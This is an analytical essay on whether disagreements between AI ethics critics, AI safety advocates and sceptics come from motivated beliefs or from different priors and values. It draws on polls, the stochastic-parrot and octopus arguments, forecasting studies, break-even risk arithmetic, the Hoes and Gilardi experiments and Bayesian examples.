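In the interview *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026), the technology journalist Brian Merchant gives a historical example. In the early nineteenth century, English craftsmen knitted each stocking in one piece. Factory owners began to use a wider frame, on which less skilled workers made flat pieces of cloth and stitched them together. These stockings fell apart sooner, but they were cheap, and the craftsmen lost their livelihoods to a machine that made a worse product. Merchant sees the same thing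 happening to illustrators, who used to supplement their income by drawing for companies' internal presentations, where an AI image that is 60% or 70% as good is good enough.

These examples also limit the reply. An image that is 70% as good as an illustrator's and costs almost nothing is a useful product. A bad tool can destroy many jobs only if it's good enough for somebody to pay for, and the number of jobs it destroys depends partly on how good it gets. Jon Bateman, the interviewer, suggested that if companies were merely using AI as an excuse for layoffs and the technology then flopped, the trend would end fairly quickly. Merchant replied that he wouldn't call AI useless and that it can write decent code. He also said that over two centuries of automation, what managers could do with a machine had mattered more than how powerful it was.

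Merchant is therefore not contradicting himself. Kelly Hayes similarly argues in *The AI Boom Is a Corporate Project. It Can Be Disrupted* that much AI may work badly, but investors have paid for the promise that it will eliminate jobs. Doctorow is consistent too, because he expects the janky AI to disappear after the crash, leaving companies with neither the machines nor the workers. But the growth of AI companies' revenue counts against his forecast. According to Bregman, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $1 billion in January 2025 to $45 billion in May 2026. Managers' fear of missing out probably drove some of this spending, as Merchant thinks, but it's hard to believe that customers increased their spending 45-fold on something that was no use to them.

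### Distrust learned from earlier hype

Merchant answered Kagan-Kans in *Actually, the left is winning the AI debate*. He cited polls in which Americans were more concerned than enthusiastic about AI, successful campaigns against data centres, state laws with majority support, and the 2023 strikes by actors and screenwriters, who demanded limits on the use of AI. Left-wing arguments about labour, energy and the unpaid use of artists' work had shaped much of this opposition.

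This is a good answer to the accusation that the left ignores AI, but not to the accusation that much of the left underestimates what AI can do, because people can organise effectively against a technology they misunderstand. However, much of the critics' own work doesn't depend on whether they are right about what AI can do. In 2026, for example, Bender and Hanna's newsletter, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, carried articles about AI in Seattle's emergency call centre, doctors who record their patients and a strike by journalists at ProPublica.

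Merchant also questioned the accusers' motives, calling Transformer an effective altruist newsletter and wondering whether people who accuse the left of ignorance want to change the terms of the debate. This is no better as evidence of motive than Mounk's "cope". Merchant observes that the accusation would be convenient for someone and infers that this is why it was made.

Catherine Bracy, in *The Critics are Right*, mostly sided with Kagan-Kans, though she leads a left-wing coalition of more than 40 groups that campaigns for AI regulation in California. She wrote that anyone who works in left-wing AI policy has to admit that many colleagues dismiss the technology. Because she is admitting this about her own side, it is more persuasive than a hostile selection of quotations. She added that politically it doesn't matter whether those colleagues are wrong.

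In Aftermath's *The Left Doesn't Hate Technology, We Hate Being Exploited*, Gita Jackson, a co-owner of the website, recalls once believing that Silicon Valley would let people work less while machines did the drudgery. Instead, companies like Uber and Lyft came to dominate their industry, and people had to work more. Jackson says that this disappointment contributed to turning to the left, and that learning how readily technology companies say whatever helps their profits contributed even more. If this memory is accurate, a judgement about technology companies produced the politics, which is the reverse of what the accusers suppose. One writer's recollection can't establish how common that is.

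Others agree that the distrust has a reasonable basis. The left-wing writer Matt Bruenig, who doesn't think of AI as autocomplete, told Kagan-Kans that the technology sector had fixated for roughly a decade on cryptocurrencies that appear to be useless for production. Companies praise their products whether or not they work, so the praise carries little information, and someone who has heard it before is right to discount it. But discounting a company's claims only returns a person to what they believed before hearing them. It gives them no reason to think the product is bad or to dismiss evidence from other sources, such as independent tests or a colleague's experience.

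Political commitment could distort a capability belief at that further step, from distrusting the companies to dismissing the technology. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *AI in Government*, cites surveys that suggest the American left has become more pessimistic about AI than the right, and urges critics of the companies to separate the technology from its owners. But this correlation doesn't establish whether politics lowered people's opinion of AI or whether left-wing people have different jobs, sources and worries.

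### The charge against people who expect advanced AI

The broadest version of the opposite charge comes from Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, in their 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle*. The acronym stands for seven movements:

- transhumanism and extropianism, which hope to improve human beings radically through technology;
- singularitarianism, which expects a sudden leap in machine intelligence;
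- cosmism, which looks forward to intelligent life spreading through space;
- rationalism, here meaning the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing;
- effective altruism and longtermism.

Gebru and Torres ask why so many organisations treat artificial general intelligence, a system with human-level or greater ability at almost everything, as an obvious goal. They trace this goal to this family of ideologies, which in their view descends from the twentieth-century eugenics movement. Adherents promise utopia or warn of extinction, and either way assume that the machine will be immensely powerful. Gebru and Torres think that talk of safety and benefit to humanity then helps companies evade responsibility for the people they harm now. They recommend building systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

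Proponents of this view document who founded and paid for these movements, which people belonged to several of them, and what they wrote. Some of the founders of AI safety indisputably expected superhuman machines long before anything like ChatGPT existed. From this history, proponents infer that the ideology produces the capability belief in people today. That may well be true of someone who read Yudkowsky at sixteen, but it explains very little about why an engineer became worried after watching a model do her job.

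The ideology also explains people's beliefs about AI capability better than it explains their priorities. If accelerationists and safety researchers inherited their high expectations of AI from the same source, something else must have led one group to fear regulation and the other to demand it.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi offer a less sweeping history. According to RealClearBooks' *Reification & Consciousness of the Tech Bro* (2026), they trace debates about AI to 1990s science fiction, especially that of Vernor Vinge, whose idea of a "Singularity" predates language models by decades. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call the models "a new force in the world" and complain that old myths hide the models' real implications.

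Dates help test this view, because a belief held in 1995 can't have come from evidence about ChatGPT. But a belief that came before the evidence can also be a successful prediction. People who expected machines to write, program and prove theorems have seen all of it happen, which gives them a better reason for the belief than they started with. The same test applies to Bender, whose theory of meaning also predates today's models. Her claim that text alone can't teach meaning is hard to check against events, but readers who took it to mean that the models would remain incompetent have been wrong.

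### The wish to live in a special time

In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the writer Freddie deBoer offers a psychological explanation for belief in an imminent AI revolution. He thinks believers are dissatisfied with modern life and doubt that gradual improvement is possible, so they hope for something that will sweep everything away. He also thinks everyone is inclined to see their own time as uniquely important, because everyone experiences the world from its centre. He says he has to resist this inclination himself.

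DeBoer's evidence is partly historical. Christians, Muslims, Jacobins and many others have expected a great break between the old world and the new, and those who predicted the end of the world have all been wrong. He also recalls that respected scientists expected the Human Genome Project to transform medicine and were disappointed by its effects. He thinks the best bet is that tomorrow will be more or less like today.

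He then gives an example of a careful writer lowering his standards. Scott Alexander, the co-author of *AI 2027*, had written a long and well-researched essay about choosing embryos by their genes. Near the end, he wondered in passing whether people would still grow old and take insulin in 2070. DeBoer was struck by how little argument Alexander gave for such an enormous claim. This is a fair criticism of the passage, but Alexander has argued for his forecasts at length elsewhere, and writers often mention only briefly a view they have already defended.

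DeBoer also cites anger as evidence. He thinks Mounk and Alexander react to doubt with a resentment that confident people wouldn't feel. This led him to guess that Mounk was defensive because AI now did most of his writing. Mounk objected strongly, and deBoer added a note accepting that this wasn't true. This was a small test of inferring motives from tone, and the inference failed. Anger can come from a threatened ego, but it can also come from believing that one's opponents are ignoring something dangerous.

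In a later essay, *The Machine God's Existence Would Insist Upon Itself, Wouldn't It?*, deBoer argued that nobody would have to persuade the public of a real transformation. He read the headline of a Ross Douthat column, which asked people to pay more attention to AI, as an expression of emotional need. In The New York Times' *The left need sharper AI politics*, Douthat agreed that nobody would need persuading once a great change arrived, but replied that it might come suddenly rather than gradually, so people should think about it beforehand.

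A few periods in history really were exceptional. Someone in Manchester in 1800 who expected the factories to change everything would have been right, even if they had believed it out of vanity. DeBoer's explanation is also hard to test, because he counts both the hope of utopia and the fear of extinction as signs of the same wish. He is no more open to contrary evidence about the models. He defends the stochastic-parrot theory by writing that "it doesn't matter what LLMs can do", since the theory describes how they work.

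### Do forecasters predict AI within their own lifetimes?

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) describes one version of the wish, a dream in which technology extends life and finally frees the mind from the body. If people believe in advanced AI because they hope it will save them from death, they should expect it to arrive just in time, a prediction that can be tested. The writer Kevin Kelly called this pattern the Maes-Garreau law.

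In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether forecasters tend to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before their own deaths. They used a database of 257 predictions about AI made from the 1950s onwards, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, and found no evidence of this tendency. *AI timeline predictions*, a post about the same data, reports that Sotala could use 37 predictions for this test. Only six of them (16%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, and most were decades away from it.

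AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* describes a later check of whether people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. If everyone expected to live to 80 and predicted AI for the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would expect to wait 50 years and a 60-year-old 20, and the correlation between age and predicted wait would be -1. The correlation in the data was -0.017, which is practically zero.

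The result is evidence against fear of death as a major influence on these forecasts, but it barely tests deBoer's theory. Someone who wants to live in a special time needs AI to arrive within their lifetime, not specifically in their last few years. Armstrong and Sotala found that predictions of 15 to 25 years were the most common. That range would suit such a person, and it would also suit a forecaster who honestly thought the problem was hard but solvable. All these predictions date from 2012 or earlier, so they aren't evidence about the motives of people who formed their views after seeing modern language models.

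In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Katja Grace (2016) later traced a different result in the paper, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of amateurs, to a spreadsheet mistake. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The Maes-Garreau law may still hold for mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mind to a computer. Pattie Maes reportedly found that people who predicted uploading expected it around their seventieth birthdays, but nobody kept her data.

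AI Impacts also suggests testing whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner, which would be a sign of wishful thinking. In the safety camp, wishful thinking should make forecasts later, because few people want a catastrophe to come early. To explain why people who fear AI expect it soon, a critic has to point to another motive, such as money or the respect of colleagues.

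### Money, status and loyalty

Companies have an obvious financial motive. In April 2023 Merchant discussed his column "Afraid of AI? The startups selling it want you to be" with Hendrix (2023), in *Is OpenAI Cultivating Fear to Sell AI?*. Three years later, in a passage quoted by Jackson, he connected a new wave of excitement to Anthropic's $30 billion investment round and to AI companies' planned share sales. The investments are documented, but it is an inference that executives make their forecasts to attract them. Kumar and colleagues think a different inference is more likely, namely that the executives have come to believe their own publicity.

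Critics also accuse the executives of a contradiction that mirrors the one about useless AI and lost jobs. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Kagan-Kans that newcomers hear company heads warn that their technology might destroy the world, watch them build it anyway, and conclude that the executives are either psychopaths or insincere. But an executive who thinks that rivals will build the technology regardless may believe that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. This belief is extremely convenient for the executive, but it is consistent with both warning about the technology and building it.

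Non-profit safety groups don't sell AI, but their staff's salaries and reputations also depend on the danger being real. Bracy says safety groups have more money for public campaigns than her side does. She doesn't claim that the money changed anyone's forecast. To show that it did, a critic would need to find people whose forecasts changed after the funding arrived. One could also ask whether funding has shaped the beliefs of ethics researchers, whose grants depend on present harms. In *AI Risks*, Schneier (2023) took the broader view that the factions were also competing over power and how society should distribute its resources.

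Some people give up money because of their forecasts. Futrelle reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and that two other researchers announced they were leaving Anthropic and Google DeepMind for METR. These departures are hard to explain by salary, but status could be a motive, since a public resignation earns admiration from people who share the fear. Accusations about motive also come from the right. Three days after Futrelle's article, *What's Behind the Sudden AI Shriek-Fest?* (2026), published in the conservative Patriot Post, called the timing of all the "doomsaying" deeply suspicious.

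Loyalty to a group is better documented, both among people who believe in AI's capability and among those who doubt it. DeBoer describes rationalist communities and AI forums where people meet any doubt with bitterness. Kagan-Kans reports that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said he would post less on Bluesky because discussing AI there was so fraught, and that a left-wing journalist then suggested chasing him off the earth as well. Such hostility can change what people say without changing what they think. Sceptics among rationalists and enthusiasts on Bluesky both have reason to keep quiet, so each group probably looks more unanimous than it is.

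### Scepticism as a political tool

Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, thought most doubt about superintelligence was honest when he wrote his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*. But he worried that companies might start to promote such doubt to avoid regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies had promoted doubt about the science that threatened them. A lobbyist could do this without having any opinion about what AI will be able to do.

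Baum was warning about what could happen, not accusing anyone of doing it. His argument also shows that a company's interests reveal little about its sincerity. Merchant expects AI companies to exaggerate the power of their products because it attracts investors, while Baum expected them to play down the danger because it keeps regulators away. Both motives are real, so a critic can find a selfish reason for whatever an executive says. Comparing what the same company tells different audiences would reveal more. If its lobbyists called superintelligence a fantasy while its executives promised it to shareholders, at least one of those statements would be insincere.

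## The view that the priorities do not depend on capability beliefs

Someone can fight biased hiring software without forecasting AI capability. If most people in both camps could also do their work without a forecast, their dispute about capability may be sincere but have very little effect on their priorities. For this view to hold, the harms that concern the ethics camp would have to persist as AI improves, and agreeing on a forecast would have to leave room for disagreement about what to do.

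### Which harms shrink as models improve

In *Stochastic Parrots*, which the pause letter cited, Bender and Gebru asked whether language models could be too big. The largest model in early 2021 had about 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They objected to size, which isn't the same as capability, though at the time developers made models more capable mostly by making them bigger. Some of the harms they listed shrink as models get better, but most don't.

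Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, as "attack them" in Hebrew. Better software should make such mistakes less often. But Bender and Gebru also warned that fluent output hides the errors that remain, because awkward wording is the only clue for a reader who can't read the original. Suppose errors fall from 1 in 100 posts to 1 in 1,000. If the police used to catch 95% of them by asking an Arabic speaker and now trust the software completely, the number of uncaught errors doubles.

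The concern about misdirected research has probably weakened the most. Bender and Gebru worried that researchers were working to beat tests of language understanding when they could have developed methods that need less data. Such methods might have served the more than 90% of languages, with over a billion users between them, that had little or no technical support. They asked whether the field had been "led down the garden path". It plainly hadn't if the aim was to build useful systems, but the complaint still has some force if the aim was to find out how understanding works or to serve small languages.

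Bias mostly stays as models become more capable, because it comes from the training text. GPT-2 learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in 2016 two thirds of American Reddit users were men. The makers of another dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 forbidden words, which also removed pages that LGBTQ people had written for one another. A model that predicts such text more accurately will also reproduce its slant more accurately. Developers can train away the open slurs, and they have commercial reasons to do so. But they then have to decide what counts as offensive, and a more capable model doesn't settle disagreements about that. Bender and Gebru point out, for example, that men and women judge sexual harassment online quite differently.

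The environmental harm depends on how much computing people use in total. Bender and Gebru cite an estimate that training one translation model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person causes about 5 tonnes a year. Engineers can reduce the computing each answer needs, but people also use a model more when it works well. Bender and Gebru also objected that flooded communities in Sudan bear part of the harm, though nobody was building comparable models for Sudanese Arabic. *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026) introduces a November 2026 podcast on which Gebru was still making the environmental case and added that the data centres aren't really necessary.

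Propaganda becomes more effective as models write better. Researchers had already got GPT-3 to write as a conspiracy theorist, and extremists could fill a message board with such text so that a potential recruit feels surrounded by like-minded people. Leaks of personal data may also increase, since larger models reproduced private details from their training text more readily than smaller ones, although developers can filter that text.

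The ethics agenda doesn't require a low opinion of AI. Someone who expects rapid progress has more reason to worry about propaganda than someone who expects a plateau. Concerns about some systems also don't depend on progress in other kinds of AI. Bender notes that people use the term "AI" for protein-folding software, chess programs, chatbots and programs that purport to identify criminals from a photograph. Better chatbots don't make the criminal-identification programs any more legitimate.

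But this supports only half of the view. Knowing that a harm persists, or even grows, isn't enough to rank it against a catastrophe that may also become more likely as AI improves.

### Not understanding and not being able

People often confuse the claim that language models don't understand language with the claim that they can't do some task. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known argument for the first claim. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) where *i* is something a speaker can use the expression *e* to convey. Understanding means working out *i* from *e*. A model trained only to predict text is given expressions but no intents, so they conclude that it can't learn the relation from any amount of text.

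Bender and Koller illustrate this with an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islanders. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict how the second islander will answer the first. Then it cuts the cable and answers in the second islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the first islander sends plans for a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", which has worked before. But when a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never encountered a stick or a bear. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

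In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, an octopus that has learned English only by intercepting messages cannot help someone who asks how to fend off a bear. With this example, they turn a claim about understanding into a claim about performance. They predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test, but today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears.

Bender and Koller's claim about understanding has not been refuted, partly because the systems have changed. Developers now train models on images, human ratings and the results of running code as well as text, and Bender and Koller allowed that such extra signals might supply meaning. The claim is also hard to refute by pointing to what models can do. Bender and Koller wrote that if translation programs trained only on separate texts in each language ever matched those trained on paired translations,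 this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might only show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. The same could be said of any task a model learns, so the claim predicts very little about what models will be able to do.

The claim that models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together, lies between the two, and experiments can test it. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to several models without giving example sentences. The languages had rules that conflicted with ordinary usage, so a model that relied on familiar patterns would be pulled towards wrong answers. The researchers collected 50 outputs per model for each rule and found that the answers shifted in the direction the instructions required. A few translations matched the answer key exactly.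 Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface statistics can't explain this, but they don't claim that the models understand as people do.

Whether such an ability amounts to understanding depends partly on the theory of meaning. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), a model trained on text may lack meaning if meaning is reference to things in the world, but arguably has some if meaning includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way a word presents its object. Philosophers could still disagree about this even if everyone agreed on what the models can do.

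Neither camp's priorities depend much on whether a model understands language or has intentions. A program that unfairly rejects an applicant has harmed her whether or not it understood her letter, and a system that could plan and deceive well enough to escape control would be dangerous even if its words expressed no intent. Bender and Gebru do draw one practical conclusion from the lack of intent, which is that synthetic text can circulate without anyone being accountable for its truth. But a law could make the company behind the model accountable, and the case for such a law is about as strong however capable the model is.

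### The same forecast, opposite policies

Accelerationists expect very powerful AI, as the safety camp does, but want companies to build it faster. Häggström describes how people have paired the ethics, safety and accelerationist camps in every possible way. At a public debate in June 2023 on whether AI threatens human existence, the accelerationist Yann LeCun and the AI ethicist Melanie Mitchell argued together against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. Häggström would prefer the ethics and safety camps to unite against the accelerationists, since both want caution. Torres, co-author of *The TESCREAL Bundle*, groups accelerationists with safety researchers and predicts that the safety researchers will join the race once they think they can control the result. If beliefs about capability determined policy, only Torres's pairing would make much sense.

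Accelerationists and the safety camp may still hold different factual beliefs about how easy superhuman machines would be to control, even if both expect them within ten years. The comparison therefore leaves open whether a forecast that included the chance of losing control would determine their priorities.

Two people who agree on a full forecast of AI may still disagree about priorities because they differ about whose lives count. Suppose both believe that superhuman AI is coming soon, that it has a 2% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that 20 years of delay would remove the danger. They also agree that each year of delay would mean 10 million deaths that AI-designed medicines could have prevented. The expected loss from going ahead is 160 million lives, and the loss from waiting is 200 million. Someone who counts only these lives will want to go ahead, while someone who also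 counts the generations that would never be born after an extinction will want to wait.

### A break-even example

The same arithmetic applies to the two camps. Suppose that existing AI will certainly harm 1 million people unless somebody acts, and that future AI might cause a catastrophe for 8 billion. If every person's loss counts equally and work on either problem is equally effective, the catastrophe deserves priority when its probability exceeds 1 million divided by 8 billion, which is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%.

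Someone else might judge work on the catastrophe to be 100 times less effective because nobody can test a remedy on a system that doesn't exist yet. They might also divide any probability estimate by ten because they consider such estimates speculative. Together, these judgements shrink the expected benefit 1,000-fold and raise the break-even probability to 12.5%.

| Estimated probability of catastrophe | Priority with equal weights | Priority with the 1,000-fold reduction |
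|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | Present harm | Present harm |
| 0.05% | Catastrophe | Present harm |
| 5% | Catastrophe | Present harm |
| 10% | Catastrophe | Present harm |
| 20% | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, cite a survey of machine-learning researchers whose median estimate of the probability of outcomes such as human extinction was 5%. At 5%, equal weights favour prioritizing the catastrophe by 400 to 1, while the reduced weights favour prioritizing the present harm by 2.5 to 1. For any estimate between 0.0125% and 12.5%, the priority depends only on the weights, so two people who put the risk at 10% and 0.05% would choose the same priority if they shared either set of weights.

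A change in forecast should change a person's priority when it moves them across their break-even point. A person with equal weights whose forecast rises from 0.001% to 0.05% should change priority, even though both numbers sound tiny. A person with the reduced weights should change when their forecast rises from 10% to 20%. Since people rarely write down their weights, an outsider who sees someone ignore a dramatic advance in AI can't tell whether that person is being stubborn or is still far from their threshold.

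The weights also depend partly on forecasts, which is a problem for anyone who says that priorities don't depend on capability beliefs. If dangerous systems are three years away and will resemble today's, researchers can already test remedies on close relatives of those systems, and 100 times less effective looks too pessimistic. If the figure is ten times instead, the break-even point falls to 1.25%. Someone who accepts the 5% estimate should then prioritize the catastrophe, even though they have changed their mind only about timing.

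So far, an unfair job rejection has counted as much as a death. If a death is 1,000 times worse, and the present harm is a million unfair rejections, the 12.5% threshold drops back to 0.0125%. But people who care most about present harms can reject this kind of calculation. They may think there is no break-even point, because a company owes its applicants fair treatment whatever else is happening, just as a doctor doesn't abandon a patient because a pandemic might come.

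In practice, people sometimes disagree because they give different weight to the possible harms. Some sceptical forecasters call even a 1% risk high, and some people have changed their priorities without changing their forecasts.

### Whether the priorities compete

Society doesn't have to rank AI's present harms against its future risks if it can attend to both, but many critics of the safety camp think it can't. A 2023 Nature editorial told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big bang, low bar* responds to it. An opinion piece in Undark said that warning of a hypothetical threat costs AI companies much less than dealing with the harm they are causing.

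Hoes and Gilardi tested whether stories about existential risk make the public less concerned about present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential threats. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the tone the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

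The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm rose by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

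One result is evidence against this view. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, the drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). The third experiment was larger and found a small change in the opposite direction, which could easily have been chance, so the drop in the second was probably due to chance too.

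*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the study to show that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far. The participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so their answers are weak evidence of the effect of years of coverage. More importantly, a participant can rate both bias and extinction a 9, but a foundation with $10 million can't give $9 million to each. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that fear of one harm doesn't reduce fear of another, but their critics' complaint is mostly about money, newspaper space and legislators' time.

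Häggström's point that alarm about catastrophe can draw people into the whole subject may hold for budgets over several years, but a parliament has limited time in each session. Some measures, such as incident reporting, serve both camps, but neither a law on deepfakes nor a limit on training very large models does, and a committee may have time for only one of the two.

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears about AI exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks, terrorist content and disinformation. Its committee did not rule out a catastrophe but judged one less likely. These legislators therefore relied at least partly on a forecast in deciding what should come first.

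## How to tell a motivated belief from a different starting assumption

To call a forecast motivated is to claim that the forecaster would have read the same evidence differently if it had pointed to a less welcome conclusion. Critics in both camps make this claim, but few test it. Two people can see the same evidence, reason correctly and end up further apart than they started. A disagreement that has survived years of shared evidence therefore doesn't show that the other side is reasoning badly, though critics more often rely on that inference than on a test.

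### Wanting to be right and wanting a particular answer

Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) is an influential psychological account of how wishes affect beliefs. It distinguishes the goal of finding the right answer, whatever it turns out to be (an accuracy goal), from the goal of arriving at a particular conclusion (a directional goal).

People who want to be accurate generally think harder. In an experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, participants judged guilt in a simulated murder trial, and those who expected to justify their verdict relied less on whatever they had read first. This only worked if they knew before seeing the evidence that they would have to justify it. Wanting to be right doesn't always improve reasoning, though. In another study, participants who expected to justify their predictions were more easily swayed by irrelevant information.

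People with directional goals want to reach a particular conclusion. According to Kunda, they still try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their wishes influence which memories and rules they search for. Someone who hopes to do well at university may recall more past successes than failures, without noticing that they could have built the opposite case from other memories. Strong enough arguments can still lead people to accept a conclusion they dislike.

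If Kunda is right, a motivated AI sceptic would remember how long self-driving cars took and forget how fast AlphaZero learned chess, rather than simply deny that a model had passed a test. A motivated believer would remember AlphaZero and forget the cars. Both would feel objective, so a person's sincere assurance that they only followed the evidence is weak evidence that they did.

Kunda was also answering an objection from the 1970s that she considered the most damaging to earlier research. Critics had argued that every experiment that seemed to show motivated reasoning had another explanation. People might draw self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions seem more plausible. Kunda responded by studying the mechanisms through which a wish could affect reasoning, but the objection persists.

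### Why most experiments confuse motive with prior belief

A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argued that the two most common experimental designs in this field often fail to separate motive from other influences on reasoning, because both designs change more than how welcome the information is. In one design, researchers describe identical methods to everyone but vary the conclusion, so that it pleases some participants and displeases others. In the other, they keep the information the same but attribute it to a friendly or hostile political source.

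*Bayesian or biased?* (2020), by the same three researchers, discusses an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan. He gave Americans a short test of reflective thinking, then told some of them that people who accept climate change tend to score higher on it and told others that climate sceptics do. Participants on the left rated the test as more valid if they had heard that people who accept climate change score higher, and participants on the right rated it as more valid if they had heard that sceptics do. Someone who already thinks that climate sceptics reason badly has a reason to doubt a test on which sceptics excel, so these ratings could reflect different starting assumptions even though they look partisan.

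Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* presents a model and an experimental design intended to distinguish political motives from a truthful weighing of evidence. The two are hard to separate because political identity usually comes with specific beliefs and years of exposure to particular information. When an experimenter switches a result so that it offends someone's politics, the new result will usually contradict those beliefs too.

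Research on climate opinion has run into the same problem. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) describe a sceptic who dismisses a scientific report on climate change and believes a newspaper article calling it a hoax. The sceptic may be protecting a cherished belief, or may want the truth but distrust scientists and trust the newspaper. The resulting opinion is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Druckman and McGrath conclude that there is little clear evidence either way on how common motivated reasoning about climate is.

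The difference matters to anyone who hopes to persuade the sceptic. Evidence from a source the sceptic trusts could work if distrust is the obstacle, but if they are protecting a belief, better evidence may achieve very little until their motive changes.

How harshly people judge a study is also a poor guide to how much it has affected them. Tappin and colleagues recall a 1987 experiment in which Kunda showed participants research linking heavy coffee drinking in women to a disease. Women who drank a lot of coffee rated the research more negatively than other participants, but still substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. An AI sceptic who harshly criticises a report of rapid progress may likewise have been more persuaded by it than the criticism suggests.

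### Three people and the same evidence

Suppose Anna and Ben disagree about whether transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did, will arrive within ten years. Anna thinks the probability is 10% and Ben thinks it is 50%. They both see a surprising result and agree that it would be four times as probable if transformative AI were near as it would be if it weren't. This number, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly evidence favours one possibility over the other.

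The calculation is easiest in odds. Anna's 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives 4 to 9, or 4 chances in 13, which is 31%. Ben's 50% is odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 80%. Their disagreement has grown from 40 percentage points to 49, although both followed Bayes' theorem exactly. Surveys taken before and after the result would show them becoming more polarised.

Clara also starts at 10%, but she thinks the result is only 1.5 times as probable if transformative AI is near. Her odds rise from 1 to 9 to 1.5 to 9, which is 14%. If two more surprises of the same kind follow, and each counts as separate evidence, the forecasts develop like this:

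| Person | Likelihood ratio | At the start | After one surprise | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 4 | 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| Ben | 4 | 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |
| Clara | 1.5 | 10% | 14% | 20% | 27% |

Anna and Ben nearly agree in the end, because enough evidence outweighs their different priors. Anna and Clara, who started with the same prior, are now about 60 points apart. Anna may think Clara is obviously refusing to accept the evidence.

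Clara's belief might be motivated. Perhaps she detests the AI companies and found reasons to give the result a likelihood ratio of 1.5, when she would have given it 4 if it had embarrassed them. But honest distrust can produce the same ratio. Suppose the evidence is a company's announcement that its model has passed a difficult test. Anna takes the announcement at face value, and thinks a model would pass with a probability of 80% if transformative AI were near and 20% otherwise, which is a ratio of 4. Clara accepts those figures but thinks there is an even chance that the company would have announced a success whatever happened. She therefore expects to see the announcement 90% of the time if transformative AI is near (half of 80% plus half of 100%) and 60% of the time if it isn't (half of 20% plus half of 100%), which is a ratio of 1.5.

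Clara could even be right to learn less from the second and third announcements than the table shows. In the table, each announcement has its own even chance of being hype. If all three come from one company, and Clara's doubt is whether that company ever admits a failure, then together they still multiply her odds by only 1.5, and she should stay at 14%. Three independent laboratories reporting the same success should raise her estimate much more than one laboratory reporting it three times.

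An unbiased person can even become less inclined to believe a claim after hearing someone make it. Druckman and McGrath point out that a listener who thinks a speaker is knowledgeable but has opposing interests may sensibly do the opposite of what the speaker advises. If Clara thought that executives boast about future models mainly when current ones disappoint, hearing a boast should lower her forecast.

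Her distrust might itself be motivated, but it might also come from experience, such as the technology sector's decade of enthusiasm for cryptocurrencies. We would learn more from how she responds when somebody she trusts repeats the test than from her 27%. If independent testers confirm that the model passed, she loses her reason for counting the result at 1.5. If she keeps the number and finds a new reason for it, Anna's suspicion becomes more plausible.

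### Different priors, different sources and sorting

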